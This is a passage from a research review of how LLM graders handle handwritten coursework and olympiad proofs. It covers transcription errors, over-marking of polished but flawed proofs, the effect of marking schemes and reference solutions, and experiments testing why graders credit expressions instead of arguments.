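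The Illinois system transcribes and grades in one step, so the model has the rubric and the correct values in its prompt while it reads the photograph. In one example from Levine and colleagues, the model noted that the photo was rotated by 90 degrees, yet reported a final answer that matched the instructor's key but that the student had not written. *Using AI Large Language Models for Grading in Education* (Mok, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) describes a milder form of the problem in an early test. When GPT-4 transcribed handwritten exam papers, it sometimes added phrases such as "let x be" that were correct but not on the page.

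Requiring the grader to quote evidence does little to guard against invented text, because the grader can quote the invented line from its own transcript. Taking a clearer photograph or showing students the transcript before they submit is more likely to help.

### Reading errors and errors of judgment

Levine and colleagues attribute 87% of Gemini's disagreements with the instructors to transcription errors and the rest to misapplied rubric rules. The 87% appears to be a plain average over the five questions. If each question is weighted by its number of disagreements, the share is closer to 75%, because most of the disagreements were on the two exam questions, where transcription errors accounted for 71% and 75%.

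Poor image quality explains much of this. In the numerical methods course, students often photographed work they had written on a tablet. In the dynamics exam, some images from the document cameras were out of focus or blurred by motion. Human graders could often work out the illegible parts from the rest, although this is subjective and can go wrong.

The rubrics also required fairly little judgment. Each question had five to nine rubric items and asked for calculations such as a vector projection or a matrix of second derivatives. The numbers varied by student, and the prompt contained the correct values for each version. Once the model had read a line correctly, it could usually compare the line directly with the rubric.

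Errors of judgment became more common when a rubric required more interpretation. One question asked for the error and the residual in an iterative calculation without saying which quantity to subtract from which, so the rubric accepted either a vector or its negative. GPT-5.1 sometimes failed to recognise the negative as valid. On this question, it wrongly withheld credit on 12% of items and gave false credit on only 1%, and misapplied rubric rules accounted for 76% of its errors.

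In the Illinois deployment, the error closest to over-optimism was giving full credit to work that was transcribed accurately but had missing elements. This happened on complex rubrics. Levine and colleagues suspect that better prompts or rubrics could reduce the error, but think it may also be an inherent limitation. They do not count these cases separately, but Gemini's rubric errors of every kind came to roughly 1.4% of all items, so this one must be rarer than that for Gemini.

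Donaldson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about handwritten physics, where they found that the main difficulty was judgment rather than transcription. The models marked perfect scripts almost without error, so the researchers reasoned that they must be able to read the handwriting. Models that were better at solving text-based physics problems also tended to grade flawed scripts more accurately (a correlation of −0.68 between solving accuracy and grading error), although the study compared only a handful of models. The two studies need not contradict each other, because scripts that researchers write for a test are probably easier to read than students' photographs, and flawed derivations require more judgment than a list of calculated values.

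However, perfect scripts are a weak test of reading, because they contain no mistakes for a model to repair as it transcribes. A model could even ignore the page, transcribe the reference solution, and still get every perfect script right. It would over-mark all the flawed ones, which would look like poor judgment. To tell misreading from poor judgment, the researchers would have to compare the transcripts of flawed scripts with what was on the page.

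One of their examples does count against the extreme case. A student working on a relativity problem left out a Lorentz transformation, which converts quantities from the particle's frame of reference to the laboratory's. Every model gave 7 out of 13, with the same marks for each part. None filled in the missing step, perhaps because nothing on the page resembled it. But on a quantum mechanics problem, the student reached the correct final formulas while defining two quantities imprecisely and compressing some of the algebra. ChatGPT-4o gave 17 out of 17, and the human marker gave 15.

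### Safeguards that mainly catch harsh marks

The Irvine team graded each answer with two rubrics to protect students who used unusual methods. The fixed rubric assigned points to particular steps, while the flexible one was based on the reasoning as a whole and allowed other valid approaches. The system kept the higher score. One student found the sum of a geometric series correctly but used confusing notation. The answer scored 2 out of 3 under the fixed rubric and 3 under the flexible one, which was also the teaching assistant's score.

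The flexible rubric sometimes gave the lower score, though. Yu and colleagues report that this could happen when individual steps were correct but did not fit together. A grader should notice this problem to avoid over-optimism, but the rule discards the lower score. Like the Brussels rule of keeping the highest of five runs, it can only raise a grade.

The rule brought the model's scores closer to the teaching assistants' than either rubric did alone on the four quizzes the team used to test it. This is weaker support than it seems, because the model's scores were too low on average, so almost any rule that raised them would have reduced the gap. Even with the rule, the model's averages on these quizzes were between 0.05 and 0.59 points too low. The team acknowledges that it has not thoroughly compared the rule with alternatives such as averaging.

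One of the system's warnings flagged correct final answers that had received less than full credit, but the system had no matching check for flawed arguments that had received full credit. For the hardest questions, the team ran another model, o3-mini, three times and sent an answer to a human if exactly one run gave full marks. This could catch an occasional generous score, but not one that appeared in all three runs.

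Kortemeyer and colleagues used a more elaborate filter for the ETH calculus exam. A statistical model used GPT-5's marks to estimate each student's ability and each rubric item's difficulty, then predicted how likely the student was to earn the item. If GPT-5's mark was far from the prediction, the filter sent the item to a human. A stricter version also sent every item that received little or no credit, because earlier studies had found LLM graders more likely to reject correct work than to accept incorrect work. The stricter filter raised R² from 0.85 to 0.95 but left about 70% of the items for humans to grade.

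False credit can pass this filter if it fits the prediction. When a strong student skips a step and GPT-5 gives credit anyway, the mark is the same as if the student had written the step down. And if GPT-5 gives false credit for the same item throughout the class, the statistical model treats the item as easy. The filter is better at finding an unexpected zero than a plausible mark that is too high.

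### Finding the cause in the written reasons

The largest scoring gap that Yu and colleagues discuss in detail is on a question that asked for the local maximum values of f(x) = x/(x² + 9). The derivative is (9 − x²)/(x² + 9)², which is zero at x = 3 and x = −3, and the local maximum value is f(3) = 1/6. The student found x = 3 but did not complete the problem. The teaching assistant gave 2 points and the model gave 5, which at first looks like a clear case of over-optimism.

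The model's written reasons suggest a different cause. It deducted 2 points for errors in the student's derivative. It gave 1 point for finding x = 3, noting that −3 was missing, and 1 for identifying the maximum, though without justification. It gave nothing for the value 1/6, which the student never calculated. The remaining 3 points must be partial credit for the differentiation. The model had added up points from a detailed rubric, and had not mistaken the work for a complete solution. The teaching assistant's rubric had only a few score levels, and the whole attempt fell into a low one. The team considers both scores defensible.

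The reasons do not explain how the student got from an incorrect derivative to the correct value x = 3. If the value follows from the student's own equation, the point is ordinary partial credit; otherwise, the model has given credit for a number that happens to match the answer. A human would have to look at the page to find out which.

The reasons an LLM grader gives for a mark can also be false. *Can an AI-tool grade assignments in an introductory physics course?* (Kortemeyer, 2023) describes an early test in which GPT-4 graded 25 solutions that language models had written to a problem about a discharging capacitor. The summary of its feedback on one solution praised the approach and the equations, although the solution had started from the equation for a charging capacitor. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a convincing explanation still doesn't prove that the student's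 work supports the mark.

Someone investigating an inflated mark therefore needs the student's page as well as the model's transcript and reasons:

- If the transcript contains something that the student did not write, the cause is a reading error, even if the grading that followed was flawless.
- If the transcript is accurate and the reasons treat a stray or unsupported expression as a finished argument, the cause is over-optimism.
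- If the reasons acknowledge the gap and award the points anyway, the likely cause is a generous rubric or a generous view of partial credit.

The Irvine and Illinois teams identified lenient grading and transcription errors by examining the model's explanations. The published analysis of the ETH calculus exam relies mostly on scores, so the half-point excess could come from any of these causes.

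## Comparisons with expert-graded proofs

Most of the coursework in these deployments required a value that a grader could look for, such as a limit or a vector. Many proof problems have no such value. Problem 1 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is to prove that, for any positive integers k and d, the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are all greater than d whenever n is odd and large enough. The conclusion is given in the problem, so an attempt that deserves no credit can end with the same sentence as a complete proof.

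Some proof problems have a short answer, which may be easier to find than to prove. A problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks for all positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every sufficiently large n. A student can guess the only solution, a = b = 1, after trying a few small numbers, but almost all the work is in proving that there are no others.

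LLM graders are very good at comparing short answers. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, by Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro checked final answers to olympiad problems against a key and agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 solutions. The team also built a grader for proofs, but used experts' marks for its main results because it did not consider the model a full substitute for experts.

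### Marking a proof from 0 to 7

Olympiad markers usually give each solution a whole number of points from 0 to 7. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a marking scheme for problem 2 of the same USAMO. In the problem, P is a real polynomial of degree n with distinct, nonzero roots. For some k smaller than n, every real polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The student must prove that P has a nonreal root. The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction.

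| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to the case n = k + 1 | 1 |
| Remove one root at a time to get n polynomials, each with a zero among its n − 2 inner coefficients, so that two of them have a zero in the same position | 2 |
| Remove both of those roots and show that the remaining polynomial has two neighbouring zero coefficients | 2 |
| Prove that a polynomial with two neighbouring zeros cannot have only real, distinct roots | 2 |

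The third step is short, but an attempt that stops before it can get at most 3 points. If b and c are the neighbouring coefficients, the shared zero gives r₁b + c = 0 and r₂b + c = 0 for two different numbers r₁ and r₂, so b and c are both zero. Naming a theorem without using it earns nothing. An attempt that sets up all the polynomials correctly, mentions Rolle's theorem and states that P has a nonreal root, but never shows that b and c are zero, would get 3 points even though it could read much like a 7-point proof.

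Ma and colleagues' experts used such schemes as a guide and gave credit for valid alternative methods. Two experts marked 41% of the solutions, and their scores were within one point of each other on 87.5% of these. The experts could also consult an AI-generated assessment as they marked, so some of their scores may have moved closer to a model's, as in the Brussels study.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts mark 48 proofs, most of them with deliberate errors. The experts gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. A model that differs from an expert by one point may therefore be as accurate as a second expert.

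### Where the extra points go

Some early model graders differed from the experts by far more than that. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025), eleven models attempted each of the six USAMO problems four times. Four experts marked the proofs, two per problem. Three models then marked the same proofs using the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded answer. The table gives average totals out of 42 for four of the eleven models, with the average for all eleven in the last row.

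| Proofs written by | Experts | o4-mini | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 | 17.1 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| All eleven models | 4.6 | 9.4 | 18.7 | 17.5 |

The paper reports that LLM graders inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. In that case, o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points, while the experts gave them 0.9. The ratio is so large because the experts' score is close to zero, so the difference of 18.6 points, nearly half the available marks, is more informative. o3-mini also gave its highest total to QwQ, whose proofs the experts considered almost worthless. o4-mini's marks were much closer to the experts', but it favoured proofs by OpenAI's own models, giving them 41.3% more points by the researchers' estimate.

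These graders are long out of date, but a stronger model showed a similar pattern. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade proofs from MathArena, a website that publishes AI models' competition solutions with expert grades. Most of these proofs had scored zero, so the team kept only about one in seven of the zeros. The team compared the two sets of scores in a confusion matrix, a grid with a row for each expert score and a column for each model score, where a perfect grader would fill only the diagonal.

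Without a reference solution, Gemini mostly gave proofs that experts had scored 0 to 3 a few points too many, and it almost never gave any proof less than 3. Its scores for proofs worth 5 or more were much closer to the experts'. Its scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the experts', but its mean absolute error was 2.32 points, and only 32% of its scores were within one point of the expert score. Giving every proof the most common score would have put 56% within one point.

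Ma and colleagues found even larger errors when DeepSeek-R1 graded proofs by two small models. These proofs averaged less than one point out of 7. When R1 had no reference solution or marking scheme, its scores were wrong by an average of 3.65 points. Nearly all of that error must be over-marking, because there were so few points to take away.

Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because when the correct score is zero, a grader can only err by scoring too high. It is also mostly a different fault from over-optimism. An over-optimistic grader would give a useless outline 7 points, as if it were a complete proof. A grader that gives it 3 points is too generous about partial progress but has still marked the proof as incomplete.

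### Polished proofs with a broken step

Ma and colleagues also found errors of that kind. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 145 problems from six competitions and 435 solutions by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They had o3 mark the solutions twice, once with a reference solution and marking scheme and once with neither. Without these documents, o3 gave a higher score in over 60% of cases. Its scores were an average of 1.7 points higher for proofs worth 0 to 2, but about 0.8 points lower for proofs worth 5 to 7.

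The researchers then read the 20 cases where the two scores differed most, by at least 4 points. They judged that 80% of these proofs were polished but contained a fundamental logical error. One was a proof for problem B5 of the 2022 Putnam competition for undergraduates. o3 called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7 when grading without the documents. When it had them, it found that a central inequality fails for some of the numbers involved, and gave the proof 1.

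That is similar to over-optimism, and even more similar to the leniency toward "rubric-shaped explanations" at Irvine. The 80% does not measure how common the fault is, because the researchers looked only at extreme disagreements. Their search would also overlook any proof whose flaws o3 missed both times.

Even with the documents, o3 sometimes accepted polished but flawed work. The team's best grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both documents and keeps the median score. Its mean absolute error was 0.93 points, and it scored 10.8% of solutions more than one point too high. One solution from the 2025 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad (APMO) closely followed the structure of the marking scheme but rewrote a key condition incorrectly, and so claimed that a whole range of values always satisfied it. Another APMO proof assigned heights to points along several paths but never checked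 that the paths do not cross, which the argument requires. A third proof depended on the false claim that an expression is never negative. ProofGrader tended to treat such mistakes as missing justification and give partial credit, although they invalidated the whole method.

Ospanov and colleagues tested this weakness more directly by adding subtle errors to correct proofs. For each of the six USAMO 2025 problems, they picked a target score and introduced errors that should lower the proof to that score. The altered proofs still closely resemble the reference solutions, so a grader that relies on resemblance should do badly.

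Three of the four models in their main comparison over-marked these proofs, even with the reference solution and marking scheme in the prompt. In single runs, the average signed error was +2.24 points for Kimi-K2.5, +1.73 for Qwen3.5-27B and +1.35 for Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Flash under-marked by 0.69. Agreement between the two experts was 0.76 on quadratically weighted kappa, the measure used in the Brussels study. No model reached 0.70 with the experts, and none exceeded 0.53 without the reference solution and marking scheme.

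The test used only 48 proofs of six problems, which had been public for over a year. Deliberate errors may also differ from the mistakes that students and models make on their own. Still, the over-marking is hard to attribute to unclear standards, because the models had the same marking scheme that the researchers used to work out the deductions.

### What a reference solution and a marking scheme change

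In ProofBench, the marking scheme reduced over-marking much more than the reference solution did. The table gives the average signed error in points for four of the graders Ma and colleagues tested.

| Grader | Neither document | Reference solution only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
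| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |

Adding a reference solution to the marking scheme made all four graders more generous. This improved o3's grading, which had been slightly harsh with the scheme alone, but the mean absolute error of the other three rose slightly. A worked solution may help a capable grader recognise progress that the scheme does not mention, but it also contains more expressions that a weaker grader can match to the proof. The averages are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

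Mahdavi and colleagues reached a similar result with a grading process in five steps:

1. The model sorts known solutions of the problem into groups that use the same approach.
2. It finds the group closest to the proof it has to mark.
3. It breaks that solution into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It divides the 7 points among them.
5. It looks for errors and for contradictions with the reference solution, then applies the rubric.

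On the MathArena proofs, giving Gemini a similar reference solution without a rubric barely reduced the mean absolute error, from 2.32 to 2.27. Using all five steps reduced it to 1.49. A version that gave points for reaching particular intermediate results, by any valid route, had the lowest error, 1.26. The five-step graders also began to give low scores to proofs that deserved them. Averaging repeated runs of the simple grader did not consistently improve the results, so the gain did not come merely from using more computing power.

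Part of the benefit in ProofBench may come from giving the model the same marking schemes that the experts used. When Ma and colleagues replaced these with newly generated schemes, o3's mean absolute error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model wrote them. This hardly matters in a course, where the instructor's own scheme defines the correct mark, but it matters more for claims that a model has become better at recognising a valid proof.

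The documents can also confuse a weak grader. Ospanov and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed more closely with experts when grading without the documents, apparently because these models often hallucinated instead of following the reference solution. Qwen3.5-9B, with its reasoning mode turned off, over-marked by 3.23 points with the documents and by 0.63 without them. But its kappa was close to zero both times, so its scores were nearly unrelated to the experts'.

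Ospanov and colleagues also tried a different remedy, in which the model writes an argument for each score from 0 to 7 and then rates how fair each argument is. Compared with a majority vote over 16 ordinary runs, this reduced Kimi-K2.5's signed error from +2.15 to +0.20 points but raised its kappa only from 0.28 to 0.35, so the average score improved without individual scores becoming much more reliable. Qwen3.5-27B's kappa rose more, from 0.30 to 0.57, but its scores went from 1.81 points too high on average to 0.98 points too low.

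### Errors in the other direction

ProofGrader under-marked slightly more often than it over-marked, scoring 12.2% of solutions more than one point too low. Some of these solutions contained a failed attempt followed by a valid proof. Human markers graded the final argument, but ProofGrader also counted the abandoned one and could give almost no points. It sometimes deducted points twice for a single mistake, once for a missing step and again for a major error. In a geometry proof for USAMO 2023, one mislabelled point led it to treat all the later angle relations as unjustified.

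*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on university mathematics. Five models attempted 272 problems in ten subjects, at a level between advanced undergraduate and early graduate. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, and seven models marked them too. The pass threshold was 0.9, which allows small gaps in the explanation but not in the logic.

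In the next table, a proof counts as sound if the experts passed it and flawed if they did not. The two approximate values follow from the published pass rates.

| Grader | All proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

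DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', largely because its errors cancelled out. Out of 100 proofs, the experts would pass about 68. DeepSeek-V3 would fail 8 of those and pass 13 of the other 32, for a total of about 72. Llama 4 Maverick was the least likely of the three to reject a sound proof, but it accepted three-quarters of the flawed ones.

The direction of the error also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's averaged 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's scores averaged 0.14 below the experts' and Grok 4's averaged 0.15 below. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts let complex analysis proofs skip routine steps that some models require, and that in combinatorics the models give credit to arguments that only look rigorous.

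The quality of the proofs may explain part of the reversal. The models that wrote them did very well in complex analysis but often failed in combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 27.3% of the problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 9.1%. A grader cannot over-mark a perfect proof, so there is much more room for over-marking in combinatorics. Comparing proofs with the same expert score in both subjects would show how much of the difference comes from the subject rather than the quality of the proofs.

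In the same study, GPT-5.2 Pro marked the proofs with a general expert rubric and again with a stricter course rubric, which penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' under the general rubric and 0.67 under the course rubric. The researchers conclude that the model largely ignores such constraints, which would limit how much a better rubric can help. But the experts had marked only with the general rubric, so a model that followed the course rubric faithfully should have moved away from their scores. The small change is therefore weak evidence about how well the model follows instructions.

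### Newer graders, cheap and expensive

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested newer models on IMO-GradingBench, the 1,000 expert-graded proofs that Luong and colleagues released. Each grader received a reference solution but no marking scheme for the problem, and had to give a score of 0, 1, 6 or 7. A score of 6 or more counted as a pass.

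On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts' pass/fail decisions 85.5% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, reached 87.5% and cost 32 cents for the whole sample, compared with about 32 dollars for Opus. The sample is too small to rank the three, and a grader that failed every proof would have agreed with the experts 71.5% of the time. The expensive models' scores had a higher rank correlation with the experts' scores (0.70 to 0.72, against 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap models), so they may be the safer choice when the exact score matters.

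Grayzel ran only the three cheap models on the full collection. The experts passed 341 of the proofs and failed 659. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Grader | Flawed proofs passed (of 659) | Sound proofs failed (of 341) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 38 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 | 16 |
| Majority of the three | 107 | 30 |
| All three must pass | 45 | 76 |

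Requiring all three models to agree gave the fewest false passes, but it also rejected more sound proofs than any single model did. The experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three models passed. When Grayzel repeated the test on ProofBench, Gemma went from the worst single grader to the best, and DeepSeek from the best to the worst. A grader that does well on one set of proofs may therefore need to be checked again on the next.

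Small models did worse in a study that gave graders no reference solution. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three sets of olympiad proofs. On average, the small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often, but they were almost as good at accepting sound ones. Grayzel suggests that a reference solution leaves a small model with less to work out for itself. This fits both results, although the two studies also used different prompts and mostly different models.

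### What a pass/fail threshold hides

A grader can agree closely with experts on which proofs pass and still be far too generous with incomplete work. Suppose experts give five proofs 0, 1, 3, 4 and 7 points, and a grader gives them 3, 4, 5, 5 and 7. With a pass mark of 6, the grader agrees with the experts on every pass and failure, but its scores are 1.8 points too high on average. Mahdavi and colleagues note that Gemini's scores would also look good by this measure, because Gemini separated complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well. Much student work falls below the pass mark, where partial credit decides the grade.

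A threshold can also exaggerate a small disagreement. Of the 45 flawed proofs that all three of Grayzel's models passed, 32 had an expert score of 4 or 5. The models could not give those scores, so they had to choose between 1 and 6, and a 6 counts as a pass. The other 13 had expert scores of 3 or less and are more plausible examples of over-optimism. Some of the disagreements may reflect different grading standards. When GPT-5.5 regraded 25 of the 45 proofs without seeing the earlier scores, it agreed with the three models on 10, sometimes on questions such as whether a student may cite a classical theorem without proof.

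Ma and colleagues showed that a grader is worse at choosing the best proof when it reports only "correct" or "incorrect". They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts scored all 464. Each grader then picked one proof per problem as the best. The experts' scores averaged 4.14 points for the proofs ProofGrader picked and 2.48 for those picked by a binary version of o3. Choosing by the experts' own scores would have given an average of 4.62.

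The binary grader does worse because it cannot rank proofs it places in the same category. ProofGrader's scores only have to be in the right order, so adding a point to every proof's score would not change which proof it chooses. Scoring a polished but flawed proof above a plain but valid one is the harmful error, and it matters even more when the scores serve as a training reward.

### Letting a computer check the proof

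Miranda (2026) argues in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* that researchers should not grade written proofs at all. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a formal proof. Once someone has translated a theorem faithfully into Lean, an AI agent can look for a proof and the kernel can check it without relying on anyone's opinion. Judgment is still needed to decide whether the formal statement means what its author intended, since a valid proof of the wrong theorem can be worse than no proof. Miranda therefore thinks that the expert hours behind QEDBench went into the wrong task.

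This argument is strong for new theorems found by AI, because good writing doesn't affect the kernel's verdict, whereas several LLM graders can all accept the same flawed proof. The usual reply is that most proofs exist only in ordinary mathematical language. Ma and colleagues describe automatic translation into formal languages as brittle, and Naik and colleagues note that it handles the ambiguity of written proofs poorly. Petrov and colleagues add that a minor slip can make a formal system reject a mostly correct argument. Better translation would weaken these objections.

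An agent that writes Lean proofs would not remove the need to grade students' work, because its proof shows that the theorem is true, which the examiner already knew. To assess a student, the software would have to translate the student's own argument, including its gaps, and an agent designed to complete proofs could easily fill them. The transcribing model at Irvine made a similar mistake when it corrected a student's arithmetic. Lean also only accepts or rejects a proof, so a person or an LLM grader would still have to decide whether an incomplete argument deserves 3 points or 5.

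## Why a grader credits the expression instead of the argument

The score alone doesn't show why a grader gave a flawed argument full marks. Researchers have suggested several explanations, which make different predictions about when false credit should appear. The table applies five of them to the constructed limit example, where the student writes "x + 2 = 5" in the margin but never cancels.

| Explanation | How the script gets 10 points | A test |
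|---|---|---|
| Matching the supplied answer | The 5 in the margin agrees with the reference solution | Change the supplied answer to 6; the credit should disappear |
| Filling in omitted steps | The grader supplies the cancelling itself | Put a wrong step where the gap was; the credit should disappear |
| Spotting keywords | "Factor" and "limit" appear in the work | Keep the words but reverse the claims; the credit should remain |
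| Fluent presentation | Neat, confident work looks finished | Rewrite the same work clumsily; the credit should fall |
| Inability to solve the problem | The grader doesn't know what a full argument needs | Use a weaker model or a harder problem; false credit should rise |

More than one of these five explanations can be true of the same grader. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists the fault as "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores logical errors and looks only at whether the final result is correct. The term describes the outcome, which any of the five could produce.

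### Why matching usually works

Suppose 100 students hand in solutions to a problem, and 60 of the solutions are complete. The expected expression appears in 95% of the complete solutions and 25% of the incomplete ones.

| | Expression present | Expression absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Incomplete | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

A grader that gives full marks whenever it finds the expression grades 87 of the 100 papers correctly. Of the 67 papers that contain the expression, 57 (85%) have complete solutions. But 10 of the 40 incomplete papers get full credit, and 3 students with complete solutions lose marks because they wrote the result in another form.

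The shortcut becomes less reliable when fewer students solve the problem. If only 20 of the 100 papers are complete, the expression appears in 19 of those and in 20 of the incomplete ones, so fewer than half of the papers containing it are complete. The shortcut is useless for proof problems that state the conclusion, and unreliable when the answer is easy to guess. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) collects olympiad problems that models answered correctly by guessing or by mishandling an inequality.

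Real solutions can show much the same pattern as the invented class. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three models write 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They labelled errors by combining annotations from physicists and two LLMs. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 130 (84%) contained no error, while all 83 with a wrong answer contained at least one.

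A rule that accepts every solution with a correct final answer and rejects the rest would have judged 213 of the 237 solutions correctly without checking any of the physics. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions it rejects and the share of sound ones it accepts, is 0.888. Eight LLMs that read the full solutions averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.637 without the reference answer and 0.796 with it. However, the rule wrongly accepts all 24 solutions that contain an error but end in the right answer.

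### Swapping the supplied answer

Yeadon and colleagues then tested matching directly by changing the supplied answer while keeping the solution the same. The LLMs had to detect whether a solution contained an error and identify the first false step. The prompt included an answer described as known to be correct and a warning that a correct final answer does not imply sound reasoning.

For 82 solutions with a wrong final answer, the researchers replaced the true answer in the prompt with the solution's own wrong one. Averaged over seven models, the share of these solutions in which the model reported an error fell by 66 percentage points, to 39 points below the share when the models had no reference answer. The researchers then paired 50 sound solutions with a wrong reference answer that another model had given to the same question, and reports of errors rose by 58 points. All seven models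 showed both the fall and the rise, as predicted.

This is strong evidence that agreement with the supplied answer affects how a model judges the steps before it. It's weaker evidence about how often over-optimism happens in a course, where the supplied answer is normally right. The models also gave verdicts on errors rather than points. As the researchers acknowledge, it's reasonable to trust an answer that the prompt describes as correct.

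Wrong answer keys do occur outside experiments. The team closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and judged the official answer wrong or physically flawed in 16 of them. If a student makes the same mistake as the instructor's key, the grader faces the same situation as in the first experiment.

The swap changes the answer in the prompt. A test closer to the limit problem would add, remove or move the "5" in the student's work and change nothing else. That would show whether the expression earns points wherever it appears or only when it looks like a conclusion.

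### Steps the student left out

The evidence that graders fill in missing steps consists mostly of individual examples. *LogicGraph* (2026), a set of logic puzzles with several valid solutions each, includes two solutions that draw the same conclusion from the same two facts, but only the first cites the rule that connects the facts to the conclusion. Prover9, a program that checks formal proofs, rejected the step in the second solution, but the LLM judges accepted it. The paper calls this a gap-filling bias.

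The missing rule was one of the puzzle's premises, so a human marker might also have treated the omission as minor. The paper also describes the opposite error. One solution argued in a single step that there was no infection, because one of two things was true and each ruled it out. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected that step when it judged the solution directly, although Prover9 confirmed that the step was valid. A judge that filled every gap would have accepted both solutions.

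Human examiners disagree about gaps too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) prints comments on a Thai bar exam answer that reached the right conclusion without naming Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that decides the case. One examiner objected to the omission, while the other considered the provision implicit. All three LLM judges noted that the section was missing and still called the reasoning acceptable. Since they had seen the gap, this looks like a generous standard rather than over-optimism. The silent transcription repairs at Irvine are more troubling because they remove the gap before anyone grades the work.

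### Keywords

*Unveiling Scoring Processes* (Wu, Saraf and colleagues, 2024) compared how LLMs and people score students' written science answers. According to a summary by the University of Georgia, the team had Mixtral, an open model now long outdated, write its own rubrics and use them to score middle school students' answers. One question asked what happens to particles when heat energy is transferred to them.

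The model often gave credit for certain keywords without evaluating the student's logic. If a student mentioned a rise in temperature, it graded the answer as if the student knew that the particles would move faster. Xiaoming Zhai, one of the researchers, calls this "over-inferring", because a human reading the same sentence could not tell what the student knew. Accuracy was 33.5% without human-made rubrics and just over 50% with them. The model relied especially heavily on shortcuts when it had seen graded examples with no explanation of the grades.

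In the temperature example, the model may have rewarded the word "temperature", or it may have understood the sentence and supplied the missing link to particle speed. One way to tell which is to have it grade the sentence "the temperature rises, so the particles slow down". A grader that only looks for keywords would still give the point, but one that fills gaps should withhold it because the student has stated the link incorrectly. The accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right, since a better rubric could help both kinds of grader.

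### Writing style and empty text

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Jadhav, Danve and Shaw tested whether writing style changes a grade when the content stays the same. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three ways: with grammar errors, in slang and with non-native phrasing. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all the versions from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore style.

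Informal language still lowered essay grades by an average of 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen. In mathematics and programming, the changes made little difference, and the only statistically significant effect was a 0.40-point drop in Qwen's mathematics grades for non-native phrasing.

The two models gave nearly every mathematics answer close to full marks, so the study doesn't show that mathematics grading is safe from surface features. Human scores for the same questions ranged from 7 to 10 and reflected completeness and depth of reasoning. The models' scores had correlations of 0.00 (Llama) and −0.04 (Qwen) with the human scores. Because the answers were all correct, a grader that matched final answers would produce this result, but so would a lenient one. The study also tested only changes that made the writing worse, so it shows that poor style can lose marks in an essay but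 leaves open whether good style can hide a gap in a proof.

Adding text that contains no new information seems to do little to raise a score. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) added material to responses that an LLM-based system then scored. Restating the scenario, or naming the skill that the question tests, changed scores by at most 0.01 standard deviations. Repeating the whole response lowered scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and only new, meaningful information raised them.

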